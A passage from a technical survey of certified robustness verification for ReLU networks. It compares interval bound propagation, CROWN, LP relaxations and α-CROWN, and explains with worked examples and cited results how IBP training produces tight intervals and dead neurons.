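Two of the assumptions concern the starting point. Every input coordinate must lie between −1 and 1, and every entry of the exact matrix |W_L ⋯ W₁| must be the same fraction τ of the corresponding entry of |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|. This fraction must remain the same for all entries when the weights change slightly. A real network is unlikely to satisfy that exactly, because some input-output pairs will have more cancellation than others.

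The remaining assumption is that the exact entries are much less sensitive to changes in the weights than the IBP entries. The gradient of each exact entry, relative to the entry's size, must be at most c times the relative gradient of the corresponding IBP entry. The value c = 1/(1 + 4M) is sufficient, where M is the largest row sum of the exact matrix, which equals the largest exact output radius when ε = 1. If M = 1, then c = 1/5, so each exact entry can be at most a fifth as sensitive as its IBP entry.

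The conclusion rests largely on this assumption, because if the exact radii barely respond to the weights, shrinking the IBP radii brings the two closer together. But the assumption isn't necessary. In the example, raising v from −1 to −0.9 violates it, since the exact radius grows by 10% while the IBP radius shrinks by only about 3%, yet τ still rises.

The ICLR 2024 text of *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* had weaker requirements, with a factor of 1/2 in place of c and no limit on the inputs. Mao and colleagues have formalised the proof of the revised theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The formal proof is good reason to trust the deduction, but it cannot show that real networks satisfy the assumptions.

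The theorem also does not cover the ordinary loss, whose gradient may favour cancelling paths, for instance when they help the network tell two classes apart. A full training step combines both gradients, so whether τ rises in practice has to be tested experimentally.

*On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) analyses IBP training of a randomly initialised two-layer ReLU network with a logistic loss. It shows that gradient descent converges to zero robust training error if the network is wide enough. This result doesn't establish how far the resulting intervals are from the exact ranges, which is what τ measures.

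### Measuring tightness in ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, τ depends on the input and the radius ε, and computing the exact output box is generally intractable. Mao and colleagues therefore use a local version of τ, which compares how fast the exact box and the IBP box begin to grow as ε increases from zero.

If no neuron's input is exactly zero at x₀, every neuron is stable in a small enough box around x₀, so the network is linear inside that box. Local τ comes from the same two matrix products as before, after removing every neuron that is inactive at x₀. For the exact product, the absolute value is taken after the matrices are multiplied. Computing local τ takes far less computation than finding the exact range over a larger box.

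Mao and colleagues tested how well local τ approximates the true value at larger radii by computing exact boxes with a mixed-integer linear programme (MILP), the same kind of exact method as the MIP in the cascade. They used PGD-trained and IBP-trained versions of CNN3, a small three-layer convolutional network. On MNIST, with a training radius of 0.05, local τ's average relative error was at most about 0.5% for test radii up to 0.05 and rose to 2.2% at 0.1.

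On CIFAR-10, with a training radius of 0.005, the error in local τ stayed below 0.3% for the PGD-trained network. For the IBP-trained network, local τ was consistently about 1.2% too high. These errors are much smaller than the differences in τ between training methods.

The evidence that local τ is accurate is weaker for larger CIFAR-10 radii. Mao and colleagues describe a radius of 0.01 as greater than 8/255, but 8/255 is about 0.031, so their check doesn't establish accuracy at that common benchmark radius. They also argue that local τ should remain accurate because only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks and at the radii usually studied. But a naturally trained network may have many more unstable neurons at a large radius.

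### Tightness and the training radius

Mao and colleagues then trained CNN3 on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05 (about 12.8/255) and compared IBP with PGD training. They tested each network at its own training radius and measured local τ, ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy, which is 100% minus verified error.

With IBP training, τ rose with the radius until it reached 0.98, where the IBP box is only about 2% wider than the exact one. PGD training barely changed τ across the same radii. Both methods train on perturbed inputs, so robustness training alone can't explain the rise, which came from penalising the interval bounds. SABR, a method that propagates intervals through only part of the input box, also raised τ.

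The dependence on the radius is consistent with how the loss works. At a tiny ε, the IBP box adds little to the ordinary loss, so removing cancelling paths barely lowers it. As ε grows, a wide interval raises the loss more. *CTBENCH* (2024), a library and benchmark for certified training, extended the measurements to more methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and also found much higher τ in networks trained for larger radii.

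This may explain why the gap between IBP and the cascade is unusually large on Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network for a test radius of 2/255. Training at a small radius would leave more cancelling paths for a better verifier to exploit. But the experiments used different architectures and measured different things, so they support this explanation but don't prove it.

The IBP-trained CNN3 networks had much lower ordinary accuracy than the PGD-trained ones, as the sign restrictions would suggest. Their certified accuracy was also lower at radii up to 0.005, even though their bounds were tighter. Mao and colleagues certified all the networks with MN-BAB, a complete verifier, so a PGD-trained network didn't need tight interval bounds to be certified. At radii of 0.01 and above, the IBP-trained networks had higher certified accuracy because they were easier to verify, which outweighed their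 loss in ordinary accuracy.

### Width and depth after training

IBP training can remove most of the looseness that width and depth cause at initialisation. Mao and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks with six hidden layers on MNIST at ε = 0.1. The next table compares the τ they measured after training with the upper limit from the formula for random linear networks of the same width and depth.

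| Neurons per hidden layer | Limit on τ for a random linear network | τ after IBP training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0020 | 0.871 | 67.71% |
| 200 | 0.0007 | 0.857 | 73.77% |
| 400 | 0.0002 | 0.803 | 79.89% |

The limit only roughly approximates the value before training, since the trained networks contain ReLUs. Still, comparing it with the trained value shows how much training changes the weights. Making the layers four times as wide reduces the limit by a factor of eight, but reduces the trained value by only about 8%.

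Certified accuracy rises as τ falls in this table because a wider network can fit the data better, and that gain outweighs the slight loss of tightness. A τ closer to 1 therefore doesn't by itself make a better certified classifier.

Wider layers help partly by keeping inputs separate. To illustrate this, Mao and colleagues consider data with d coordinates that all lie in a k-dimensional subspace. One linear layer can compress each data point to k numbers, and a second can reconstruct it perfectly. But when these layers propagate a box around the point, the box grows. For a randomly oriented subspace and a large d, the expected IBP radius of the reconstruction is about 0.64k times the input radius, and the exact radius is about 0.8√k times the input radius when k is also large. With k = 20, these factors are roughly 12.7 and 3.5. If the middle layer has d neurons instead, it can copy each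 coordinate separately, and neither radius grows.

Mao and colleagues also varied depth, training convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They measured IBP-certified accuracy on the training images, which shows how well each network fit the certified objective rather than how well it generalises. As layers were added, accuracy rose up to seven layers and then fell, while tightness fell up to seven layers and then rose.

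They argue that very deep networks can no longer fit the data well because keeping the intervals narrow requires very strong alignment between the weights. The rise in τ beyond seven layers fits this account. But deep networks can also be harder to optimise for other reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

Mao and colleagues varied the width of the seven-layer network from half to 16 times its standard size. As width increased, training accuracy rose by smaller and smaller amounts, and τ declined gradually. Doubling the width of the IBP-trained network raised certified test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255. At 8/255, certified accuracy fell slightly, from 34.17% to 33.98%, although they state that greater width improved it in every setting.

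### What tightness implies for CROWN

τ compares IBP with the exact box, so it describes the gap between IBP and CROWN only when CROWN is exact. CROWN is exact in a linear network because there are no ReLUs to relax and backward substitution multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values. In that case, τ equals CROWN's bound width divided by IBP's. The same is true in a ReLU network if the box is small enough for the interval bounds to show that every neuron is dead or active. Local τ can therefore be read as the ratio of CROWN's width to IBP's in the limit of very small boxes.

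At larger radii, unstable neurons also loosen CROWN's bounds. If τ is 0.02, the exact range is fifty times narrower than IBP's, but CROWN may remove most of that excess width or only a little of it. A low τ therefore means that IBP's bounds are loose, but it can't be used to determine which other incomplete verifier would give tighter ones.

A high τ limits how much any other verifier can improve on IBP. No sound bounds can be narrower than the exact range, so if τ is 0.98 for a given margin and box, switching from IBP to another verifier can reduce the bound width by at most 2%. CROWN could still be looser than IBP, because τ doesn't measure the error CROWN adds at unstable neurons.

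## How inactive neurons leave linear relaxations little to gain

IBP training can also narrow an interval by making a neuron dead, so that it outputs zero for every input in the box. IBP, CROWN and the LP all treat dead neurons the same way, so the tighter methods have few places to improve on IBP in a network with many of them. Lyu and colleagues give this as the reason linear methods gain so little on IBP-trained networks.

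### What each method does in each state

Lyu and colleagues prove that IBP is the special case of CROWN in which both bounding lines are constant, with ReLU(l) below and ReLU(u) above. This makes it possible to compare the methods one neuron at a time:

| State | IBP | CROWN | LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead (u ≤ 0) | h = 0 | h = 0 | h = 0 |
| Active (l ≥ 0) | l ≤ h ≤ u | h = z | h = z |
| Unstable (l < 0 < u) | 0 ≤ h ≤ u | az ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and CROWN's upper line |

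For an active neuron, IBP keeps only the range of h and loses the fact that h equals z. For an unstable neuron, all three methods lose information, but in different amounts. With l = −1 and u = 3, IBP allows a rectangle of area 12 in the plane of z and h. CROWN allows a triangle of area 6 if its lower line is the constant zero, and the LP allows a triangle of area 1.5. Output widths also depend on the later weights, so these areas don't translate directly into them.

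The methods must also identify the same neurons as dead. If IBP's bounds prove a neuron dead, any tighter bounds do too. But CROWN may prove a neuron dead when IBP's wider interval still crosses zero, which gives CROWN an advantage.

### When no neuron is unstable

If every neuron is dead or active, CROWN and the LP are exact, but IBP also needs the remaining paths to agree in sign. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, give a small example with one input x between 0 and 1:

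h₁ = ReLU(x + 2),  h₂ = ReLU(−x + 2),  y = h₁ + h₂.

Both neurons are always active, and y equals 4 for every x. CROWN and the LP find this value, but IBP adds the intervals [2, 3] and [1, 2] and returns [3, 5].

If the second neuron's bias is −1 instead of 2, its input lies between −2 and −1, so the neuron is dead and y = x + 2. All three methods then return the exact range, [2, 3], because the second path no longer cancels the first. So IBP's tightness depends on whether a stable neuron is dead or active, while CROWN and the LP handle both exactly.

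### Why interval training switches neurons off

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* that inactive neurons have tighter interval bounds than active or unstable ones, so IBP training tends to push neurons towards inactivity. For example, a neuron with the input interval [1, 3] passes an interval of width 2 to the next layer. Lowering its bias by 4 moves the input interval to [−3, −1] and reduces the output width to zero, without changing the sign of any weight.

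Shi and colleagues found that the imbalance was worse with a shorter warm-up, the phase in which training gradually raises ε.

### Neuron states by training method

Lyu and colleagues counted neuron states in a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP at 2.2/255. At a test radius of 2/255, an average of most of its neurons over 100 test images were dead. In a naturally trained network of the same architecture, more than 95% of neurons were unstable at that radius, including almost all of those in the later layers. Most neurons were also dead in an MNIST network trained with IBP at 0.4 and tested at 0.2.

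Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, the paper that introduced SABR, report percentages for CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. These are averages over all layers and test images:

| Training | Dead | Active | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 73.2% | 25.6% | 1.18% |
| SABR | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.67% |
| PGD | 19.3% | 15.2% | 65.5% |

On unperturbed images, 73.8% of neurons were inactive in the IBP-trained network and 63.5% in the PGD-trained one. Nearly all of the IBP-trained network's inactive neurons provably stayed inactive over the whole perturbation box, compared with fewer than a third of the PGD-trained network's. IBP training therefore affects whether neurons stay inactive under perturbation much more than it affects how many are inactive without it.

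More neurons become unstable as the radius ε grows, so the same network can have almost no unstable neurons at one radius and mostly unstable neurons at another.

The number of neurons counted as unstable also depends on the verifier used to compute l and u. Lyu and colleagues and Müller and colleagues both used interval bounds, which overcount unstable neurons. Xiao and colleagues measured the excess on an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1. In the 100-neuron third layer, an average of about 70 neurons were unstable according to interval arithmetic, compared with about 32 according to a complete verifier with tighter bounds. In the first layer, both methods gave a count of 61 because interval bounds are exact there. The 95% figure for the naturally trained network is therefore an upper limit on the share of neurons that can switch on and off within the box.

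Mao and colleagues cite a figure of about 1% unstable neurons from Müller and colleagues, who reported it for their IBP-trained network at 2/255. The figure doesn't apply to networks trained in other ways, so it is compatible with 95% for a naturally trained network. In the same experiment, the PGD-trained network's share of unstable neurons was more than 50 times as high, though interval bounds probably exaggerate the difference.

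### The neurons that remain active

Dead neurons can't fully explain why IBP is so accurate after IBP training. About a quarter of the neurons in Müller and colleagues' IBP-trained network were active, and CROWN is exact for those while IBP is not.

The previous section's formula for random weights gives a rough estimate of this effect. In a two-layer linear network with 500 hidden neurons, removing three quarters of them at random raises τ only from about 0.056 to about 0.11, so IBP's box would still be about nine times too wide. For IBP to be nearly exact, the surviving paths must also mostly agree in sign.

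Müller and colleagues also computed the robust loss of an IBP-trained network with both interval bounds and CROWN, and CROWN gave no improvement over interval bounds. This is consistent with the active paths already being aligned, although CROWN's usual choice of lower line could have hidden a small gain.

### Changing the activation function

Lyu and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing ReLU with LeakyReLU, which outputs ηz instead of zero when z is negative, where η is a small slope such as 0.01. A neuron with only negative inputs then outputs a scaled copy of its input. CROWN represents this exactly with the line h = ηz, but IBP keeps only the interval from ηl to ηu. If dead neurons are the reason the two methods give similar bounds, the bounds should differ more when η is larger.

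The *Supplementary Materials* describe a test on a CIFAR-10 network that the researchers trained with IBP at 8.8/255. They replaced its ReLUs with LeakyReLUs, kept the weights, and computed margin bounds at 8/255. The gap between IBP and LBP, the faster linear method, grew with the LeakyReLU slope η. At a slope of 0.01, LBP's bounds were much tighter than IBP's.

The swap also reopens paths through previously dead neurons. The IBP loss sends no gradient through a dead neuron, so training put little pressure on the signs along those paths to align. The experiment therefore supports the explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of dead neurons from that of sign alignment.

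In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained networks with different activation functions from the start. One of these was ParamRamp, their own design, which follows LeakyReLU up to a trainable threshold and then flattens out. The next table gives verified errors on CIFAR-10 after IBP training at 2.2/255, tested at 2/255:

| Activation | IBP | CROWN-LBP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 55.19% | 54.38% | Different networks |
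| LeakyReLU, slope 0.01 | 52.02% | 47.26% | 4.76 |
| LeakyReLU, slope lowered from 0.01 to 0 | 53.77% | 51.62% | 2.15 |
| ParamRamp, outer slopes 0.01 | 48.39% | 47.19% | 1.20 |
| ParamRamp, outer slopes 0 | 53.09% | 52.28% | 0.81 |

The gap between verifiers is much wider with LeakyReLU than the ReLU figures suggest, as the explanation predicts. But the 0.81-point difference between the two ReLU errors doesn't measure that gap, because the errors come from different networks. Lyu and colleagues copied the IBP error from earlier work and computed the CROWN-LBP error on a network they had retrained.

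The third row gives a fairer comparison. The network's slope reached zero during training, so the final network is an ordinary ReLU network, and both errors describe that network. The gap is less than half the gap for a constant slope of 0.01, but it is still 2.15 points, which suggests that a network's training history matters as well as its final activation function.

With outer slopes of zero, a ParamRamp neuron whose input stays above the threshold outputs a positive constant, which IBP and CROWN both represent exactly. The small gap in the last row also fits the idea that the methods agree wherever a neuron's output is constant, even if that constant isn't zero.

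At 8/255 the effect is much weaker. CROWN-LBP lowered the LeakyReLU network's verified error by only 0.60 points, from 69.05% to 68.45%. It lowered the error of the comparable ReLU network from the earlier section on bound widths by 0.12 points. A leaky slope therefore doesn't guarantee a large gap. Training at the larger radius probably aligned more of the paths, including those through neurons with negative inputs.

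None of these experiments changes only the neuron states, because the networks also differ in their weights and accuracy. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) considers the number of unstable neurons a good indicator of how loose a relaxation is, but similarly notes that no experiment can change that number while keeping everything else about the network fixed.

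### Training directly for stability

Xiao and colleagues trained networks to have fewer unstable neurons without using a certified loss. They added a penalty to adversarial training for each neuron:

−tanh(1 + lu).

The penalty is close to its minimum of −1 when l and u have the same sign, because their product is positive, and it rises towards 1 as opposite signs make the product more negative. The penalty therefore favors dead and active neurons equally. Both bounds are computed with interval arithmetic, and most of the experiments use a refined version that keeps some cancellations through active neurons.

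The verifier that benefited was complete, based on MILP, and limited to 120 seconds per image. It uses a binary variable for each unstable neuron, so the problem is easier to solve when more neurons are stable. The table compares networks without and with the penalty.

| Setting | Unstable neurons | Average solving time | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 6.43 → 0.49 s | 91.58% → 94.33% | 98.94% → 98.68% |
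| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.75 → 13.50 s | 45.53% → 45.93% | 64.64% → 61.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.91 → 22.33 s | 7.09% → 20.27% | 50.69% → 40.45% |

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 nearly tripled, mainly because the solver finished more proofs within the time limit. The network's accuracy under PGD fell from 31.28% to 26.78%, so the network itself didn't become more robust to attack.

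Xiao and colleagues expected stability to tighten relaxation-based bounds too, but they didn't measure this for IBP, CROWN or the LP. The comparison of neuron states suggests that CROWN and the LP would benefit more than IBP. The penalty favors active neurons as much as inactive ones, and it doesn't directly require the paths through active neurons to agree in sign. Shi and colleagues cite later work in which this penalty did not improve certified training.

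### The cost in gradients and capacity

Lyu and colleagues identify two drawbacks of having so many dead neurons. Gradients from the ordinary loss and the IBP loss can't pass through a dead neuron, which may stop the network from learning. The network can also represent less, because most hidden outputs are zero. Both drawbacks depend on the image, since a neuron that is dead for one image may be active for another. An average of 73% dead neurons therefore doesn't mean that 73% of the network is never used.

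LeakyReLU lets gradients through, so it should help if blocked gradients are the main problem, but its results were mixed. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the LeakyReLU network misclassified 32.3% of unperturbed images, compared with 39.22% for the published ReLU network. On the smallest MNIST architecture, trained and tested at ε = 0.4, LeakyReLU raised the share of unperturbed images misclassified from 5.05% to 9.59% and IBP's verified error from 18.25% to 27.20%.

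ParamRamp with outer slopes of zero lowered the verified error on that MNIST architecture to 13.55%, even though its flat regions still block gradients to the incoming weights. This suggests that limited capacity had been a bigger problem there than blocked gradients. However, ParamRamp also adds a trainable threshold to every neuron, so the compared networks aren't otherwise identical.

Shi and colleagues tried to keep more neurons active while still using ReLU. They recentred each layer's inputs with batch normalisation and penalised imbalanced neuron states during warm-up. With these changes and a new weight initialisation, they reached a verified error of 65.03% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 160 passes through the training data. Earlier methods needed hundreds or thousands of passes and had higher verified errors on the same architecture.

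## Why CROWN can be looser than intervals on an interval-trained network

Aligned signs and dead neurons explain why CROWN gains little over IBP after IBP training. They don't explain why it can do far worse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, computed verified errors for IBP-trained convolutional networks with four layers. They used IBP, CROWN and the convex adversarial polytope (CAP), which is the fast bound that Wong and Kolter derived from the LP:

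| Dataset | ε | IBP | CROWN | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% | 99.98% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 23.49% | 36.85% | 44.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

All three methods are sound, so the true error on MNIST at ε = 0.3 is at most 10.68%. CROWN failed there on at least 54.58% of the test images that IBP could verify. The gap between the two grows quickly with the radius, from 1.2 percentage points on MNIST at ε = 0.1 to 82.8 points at ε = 0.4.

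Jovanović and colleagues found the same reversal on two MNIST architectures, a fully connected network with five layers and a convolutional one with three. The next table gives the percentage of images that each method certified after IBP training. (The published table appears to have its CROWN and DeepZ headings the wrong way round, because only the opposite labelling matches the paper's other results. The figures below follow that reading.)

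| Network | ε | IBP | hBox | CROWN-IBP | CROWN | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 84.1 | 67.0 | 44.7 |
| Fully connected | 0.3 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 64.5 | 25.5 | 3.7 |
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 92.3 |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 64.9 | 46.7 | 12.4 |

hBox certified almost exactly as many images as IBP. It differs from CROWN only at unstable neurons, where it bounds the output between two constants. CROWN's upper line never lies above hBox's upper constant, so CROWN's extra looseness comes from its lower line.

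### One unstable neuron

For a neuron whose input z lies between l = −1 and u = 2, CROWN bounds the output h from below with a line h ≥ az. The adaptive rule sets the slope a to 0 if |l| > u and to 1 otherwise. Here u is larger, so the lower line is h ≥ z. The area between it and the upper line is 1.5, compared with 3 for the lower line h ≥ 0.

Suppose the output is ReLU(z). Its true minimum is 0, and IBP finds this value exactly because ReLU(−1) = 0. CROWN with the adaptive rule uses z as the lower bound on ReLU(z) and returns −1. This relaxation has a smaller area but gives a worse bound, because its lower line is below zero at the left end of the interval, where the minimum lies.

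Suppose the output is ReLU(z) − z. A network computes something like this when a second path carries −z to the same output, for instance through a neuron that stays active over the whole box. The true minimum is again 0. The lower bound h ≥ z gives z − z = 0, the exact minimum. With the lower bound h ≥ 0, CROWN minimises −z and returns −2. IBP also returns −2, since it combines the smallest value of ReLU(z) with the largest value of z.

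### How much cancellation the adaptive rule needs

The two cases are the ends of a range. Let the output be ReLU(z) − cz, where c is the fraction of z that other paths cancel. For any c from 0 to 1 the true minimum is 0, reached at z = 0. With a lower line of slope a, CROWN minimises (a − c)z over the interval from −1 to 2:

| c | True minimum | Slope 0, and IBP | Slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
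| 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Slope 1 gives the better bound when c exceeds 1/3. For a general interval [l, u], the threshold is |l|/(|l| + u), so if a neuron's input interval is mostly positive, a little cancellation is enough to make slope 1 better.

The same calculation shows why the adaptive rule is a sensible default when nothing is known about the later layers. Over all values of c from 0 to 1, the largest possible loss is u with slope 0 and |l| with slope 1. The rule picks the slope whose largest loss is smaller.

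Training on interval bounds (IBP) removes cancelling paths. In an expression of the form ReLU(z) − cz, this pushes c towards zero, or below zero when the paths reinforce each other. For example, if z has lower bound l = −1, the true minimum of ReLU(z) + 0.5z is −0.5. Replacing ReLU(z) with the slope-0 lower bound, 0, gives exactly −0.5, while the slope-1 lower bound, z, gives −1.5. Without cancellation, the slope-0 bound gives the exact minimum and the slope-1 bound is too low by |l|.

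Naturally trained networks still contain plenty of cancellation, and on them the adaptive rule usually gives narrower bounds than the tight rule, as Lyu and colleagues found on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Jovanović and colleagues took a naturally trained MNIST network and fixed the slope of every unstable neuron at 0, and separately at 1. Both choices made the bounds slightly looser. The evidence for the adaptive rule is empirical, and Lyu and colleagues point out that minimising the area between the lines is only an intuition that guarantees nothing about the output.

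CROWN's bound can also jump when a neuron crosses from one case to the other. In an example from Jovanović and colleagues, the input x lies between −1 and 1 and the output is ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is an adjustable bias. For any w from −1 to 1, the true minimum is 1, and IBP returns this value. CROWN also returns 1 when w is zero or negative. When w is positive, u exceeds |l|, so the slope switches to 1 and the lower bound becomes w. Raising w from zero by an arbitrarily small amount therefore drops the bound from 1 to almost 0.

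DeepZ, which is equivalent to CAP, allows negative outputs from every unstable neuron, whereas CROWN allows them only from those with u ≥ |l|. DeepZ's lower line has the same slope as its upper line, u/(u − l). On the interval from −1 to 2, the lower line falls to −2/3, which is better than the −1 that CROWN's adaptive rule gives. On the interval from −2 to 1, it again falls to −2/3, but the adaptive rule chooses the constant zero, which is the ReLU's true minimum. IBP training pushes neurons towards inactivity, so many of the remaining unstable neurons may have mostly negative intervals. That would explain why CAP and DeepZ do even worse than CROWN in both tables, although neither paper reports the intervals needed to check it.

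### How the loss grows with depth

A loss of 1 at a single neuron sounds harmless next to verified errors near 100%, but later layers multiply it. Consider a network with two neurons in each hidden layer and every weight equal to 1. Both neurons in the first layer receive the same input z, between −1 and 2. Each neuron in a later layer receives the sum of the two outputs before it, and the network's output is the sum of the last two. No paths cancel, so IBP is exact:

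| Hidden layers | Exact range and IBP | CROWN, adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 4] | [−2, 4] |
| 2 | [0, 8] | [−4, 8] |
| 3 | [0, 16] | [−8, 16] |
| 10 | [0, 2,048] | [−1,024, 2,048] |

CROWN's upper bounds are exact, but its lower bound doubles in magnitude with every layer. With ten neurons per layer, its magnitude would grow tenfold with each layer, and the bound would reach −100,000 after five layers.

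The adaptive rule also makes CROWN misclassify neurons. From the second layer on, every neuron in this example is active because it adds up non-negative numbers, and IBP's intervals prove this. CROWN's lower bound for the second layer is −2, so CROWN treats those neurons as unstable and relaxes them too.

CROWN can make a dead neuron look unstable in the same way. Suppose a second-layer neuron receives −ReLU(z), with z again between −1 and 2. Its input is never positive, so its output is always zero, and IBP's interval [−2, 0] proves this. Because ReLU(z) has a negative coefficient, CROWN computes the upper bound on −ReLU(z) from the lower line, h ≥ z. This gives −z, which can be as high as 1. CROWN's interval is therefore [−2, 1], which allows the neuron to output up to 1. Most neurons in an IBP-trained network are dead, which makes the network easier to verify, but a verifier loses much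 of this benefit if it can't prove that they are dead.

This explains why CROWN-IBP certified 64.9% of the images on the convolutional network at ε = 0.3 in the results of Jovanović and colleagues, while full CROWN certified 46.7%. CROWN-IBP takes its hidden intervals from IBP, so the neuron in the last example stays dead, and the adaptive rule can loosen the bounds only in the final backward pass. On naturally trained networks the order is reversed, because CROWN's own hidden intervals are tighter than IBP's there.

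At ε = 0.3, CROWN certified about half as many images as IBP on the three-layer network and about a third as many on the five-layer one, which is also consistent with this explanation. The architectures differ in more than depth, so this is weak evidence by itself.

False unstable neurons may also explain why the reversal can be so large even though few neurons are unstable under IBP's intervals. A few in the early layers are enough to widen the intervals of many later neurons. Confirming this would require counting neuron states under CROWN's intervals as well as IBP's, which none of the experiments above did.

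### A lower line that is never looser than IBP

Lyu and colleagues traced the reversal, in which CROWN gives looser bounds than IBP, to the choice of lower line. They compared CROWN's lines with IBP's to prove that the tight rule, which always uses the constant zero as the lower line for an unstable neuron, removes the reversal.

IBP is CROWN with constant (zero-slope) lines. The backward pass ends after one layer, because replacing the hidden outputs with constants leaves no z to substitute. The resulting bound is the same sum of constants that IBP computes.

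In each of the three neuron states, the tight rule's lines are at least as close to the ReLU as these constants everywhere between l and u.

The last step is a theorem from earlier work, which the *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* restates. If one set of lines is at least as tight as another for every neuron, CROWN's output bounds with the tighter set are at least as tight. The theorem requires that when CROWN uses the looser lines to recompute the bounds on each hidden layer, the results stay within the intervals for which the lines were built. This condition is needed because a line that is closer to the ReLU between l and u can be further away beyond them. IBP's constant lines always meet the condition because they reproduce IBP's own intervals.

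For methods that all use the tight rule, the resulting order of the lower bounds is

IBP ≤ {LBP, CROWN-IBP} ≤ CROWN-LBP ≤ CROWN.

The upper bounds follow the opposite order, and the theorem gives no order between LBP and CROWN-IBP. The result holds for every ReLU network, however it was trained.

The argument does not hold at unstable neurons under the adaptive rule. The bound h ≥ z is tighter than h ≥ 0 when z is positive and looser when z is negative, so neither is tighter over the whole interval. The theorem is therefore consistent with either rule giving tighter bounds on a given network.

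Lyu and colleagues link the outcome to the training loss. IBP training minimises a loss computed with constant lines, so it finds weights for which constant lines work well, but the loss does not favour weights that suit the line h ≥ z. The mismatch is even more extreme when IBP verifies a CROWN-trained network. On a convolutional MNIST network that Jovanović and colleagues trained with CROWN's bounds for ε = 0.3, CROWN certified 70.2% of the images and IBP certified none.

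### Changing only the lower line

Lyu and colleagues tested the theorem on the CIFAR-10 network they trained with IBP at 8.8/255 and evaluated at 8/255. They ran each linear method twice on the same weights, changing only the rule for the lower line. IBP has no such rule, so its figures are the same in both cases.

| | IBP | CROWN-IBP | LBP | CROWN-LBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified error, adaptive rule | 70.10% | 85.66% | 100% | 99.99% |
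| Verified error, tight rule | 70.10% | 70.01% | 70.05% | 69.98% |
| Average margin bound, adaptive rule | 2.125 | −12.016 | −245,860 | −151,630 |
| Average margin bound, tight rule | 2.125 | 2.152 | 2.128 | 2.152 |

(The caption describes all the results as averages over 100 test images. Verified errors such as 99.99% need a larger sample, so they probably cover the whole test set.)

The average margin bound from LBP falls from about 2 to about −250,000 when the lower line changes. The bound from CROWN-IBP falls far less, because CROWN-IBP uses the adaptive rule only in its final backward pass. CROWN-LBP makes the same final pass but starts from LBP's hidden intervals, and its bound is almost as loose as LBP's. So most of the loosening in this network comes from the hidden layers, as in the dead-neuron example.

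Full CROWN is missing from this experiment because it needed too much memory. The evidence about how it behaves with the adaptive rule comes from the smaller networks studied by Zhang and colleagues and by Jovanović and colleagues. With the tight rule, full CROWN's verified error could not have exceeded CROWN-LBP's 69.98%.

The tight rule removes the reversal but leaves the linear methods with only the small advantage over IBP described earlier. Using it everywhere would also make a verifier somewhat less accurate on naturally trained networks.

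### Optimising the slope of each neuron

Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, so a verifier can search for the slopes that give the best bound on each network instead of using one rule for all of them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed this approach in *Fast and Complete*. It is now known as α-CROWN, after the symbol for the slopes.

Write L(x, α) for the linear lower bound on the margin that CROWN's backward pass gives with slopes α. α-CROWN looks for the slopes that make the minimum of this function over the box as large as possible:

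maximise over α the minimum over x of L(x, α), with every slope between 0 and 1.

After each backward pass, the verifier takes a small gradient step on every slope to raise the bound, then clips each slope to the range from 0 to 1. The bound is valid at every step, so the verifier can stop at any time.

In the earlier example, the output is ReLU(z) − cz with c = 0.5. The adaptive rule starts at slope 1, which gives a bound of −0.5. Lowering the slope raises the bound until the slope reaches 0.5, where the lower line exactly cancels the other path and the bound equals the true minimum of 0. Neither slope 0 nor slope 1 achieves this. If c = 0, there is nothing to cancel, and the same steps lower the slope to 0, which gives the same lower line as the tight rule.

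Xu and colleagues, following Salman and colleagues, note that the slopes correspond to dual variables of the LP relaxation. The best possible slopes therefore give the same bound as the LP when both use the same hidden intervals. An earlier section showed that the LP bound can't be looser than IBP's if the LP's hidden intervals are at least as tight as IBP's. Under that condition, the bound from the best possible slopes can't be looser than IBP's either.

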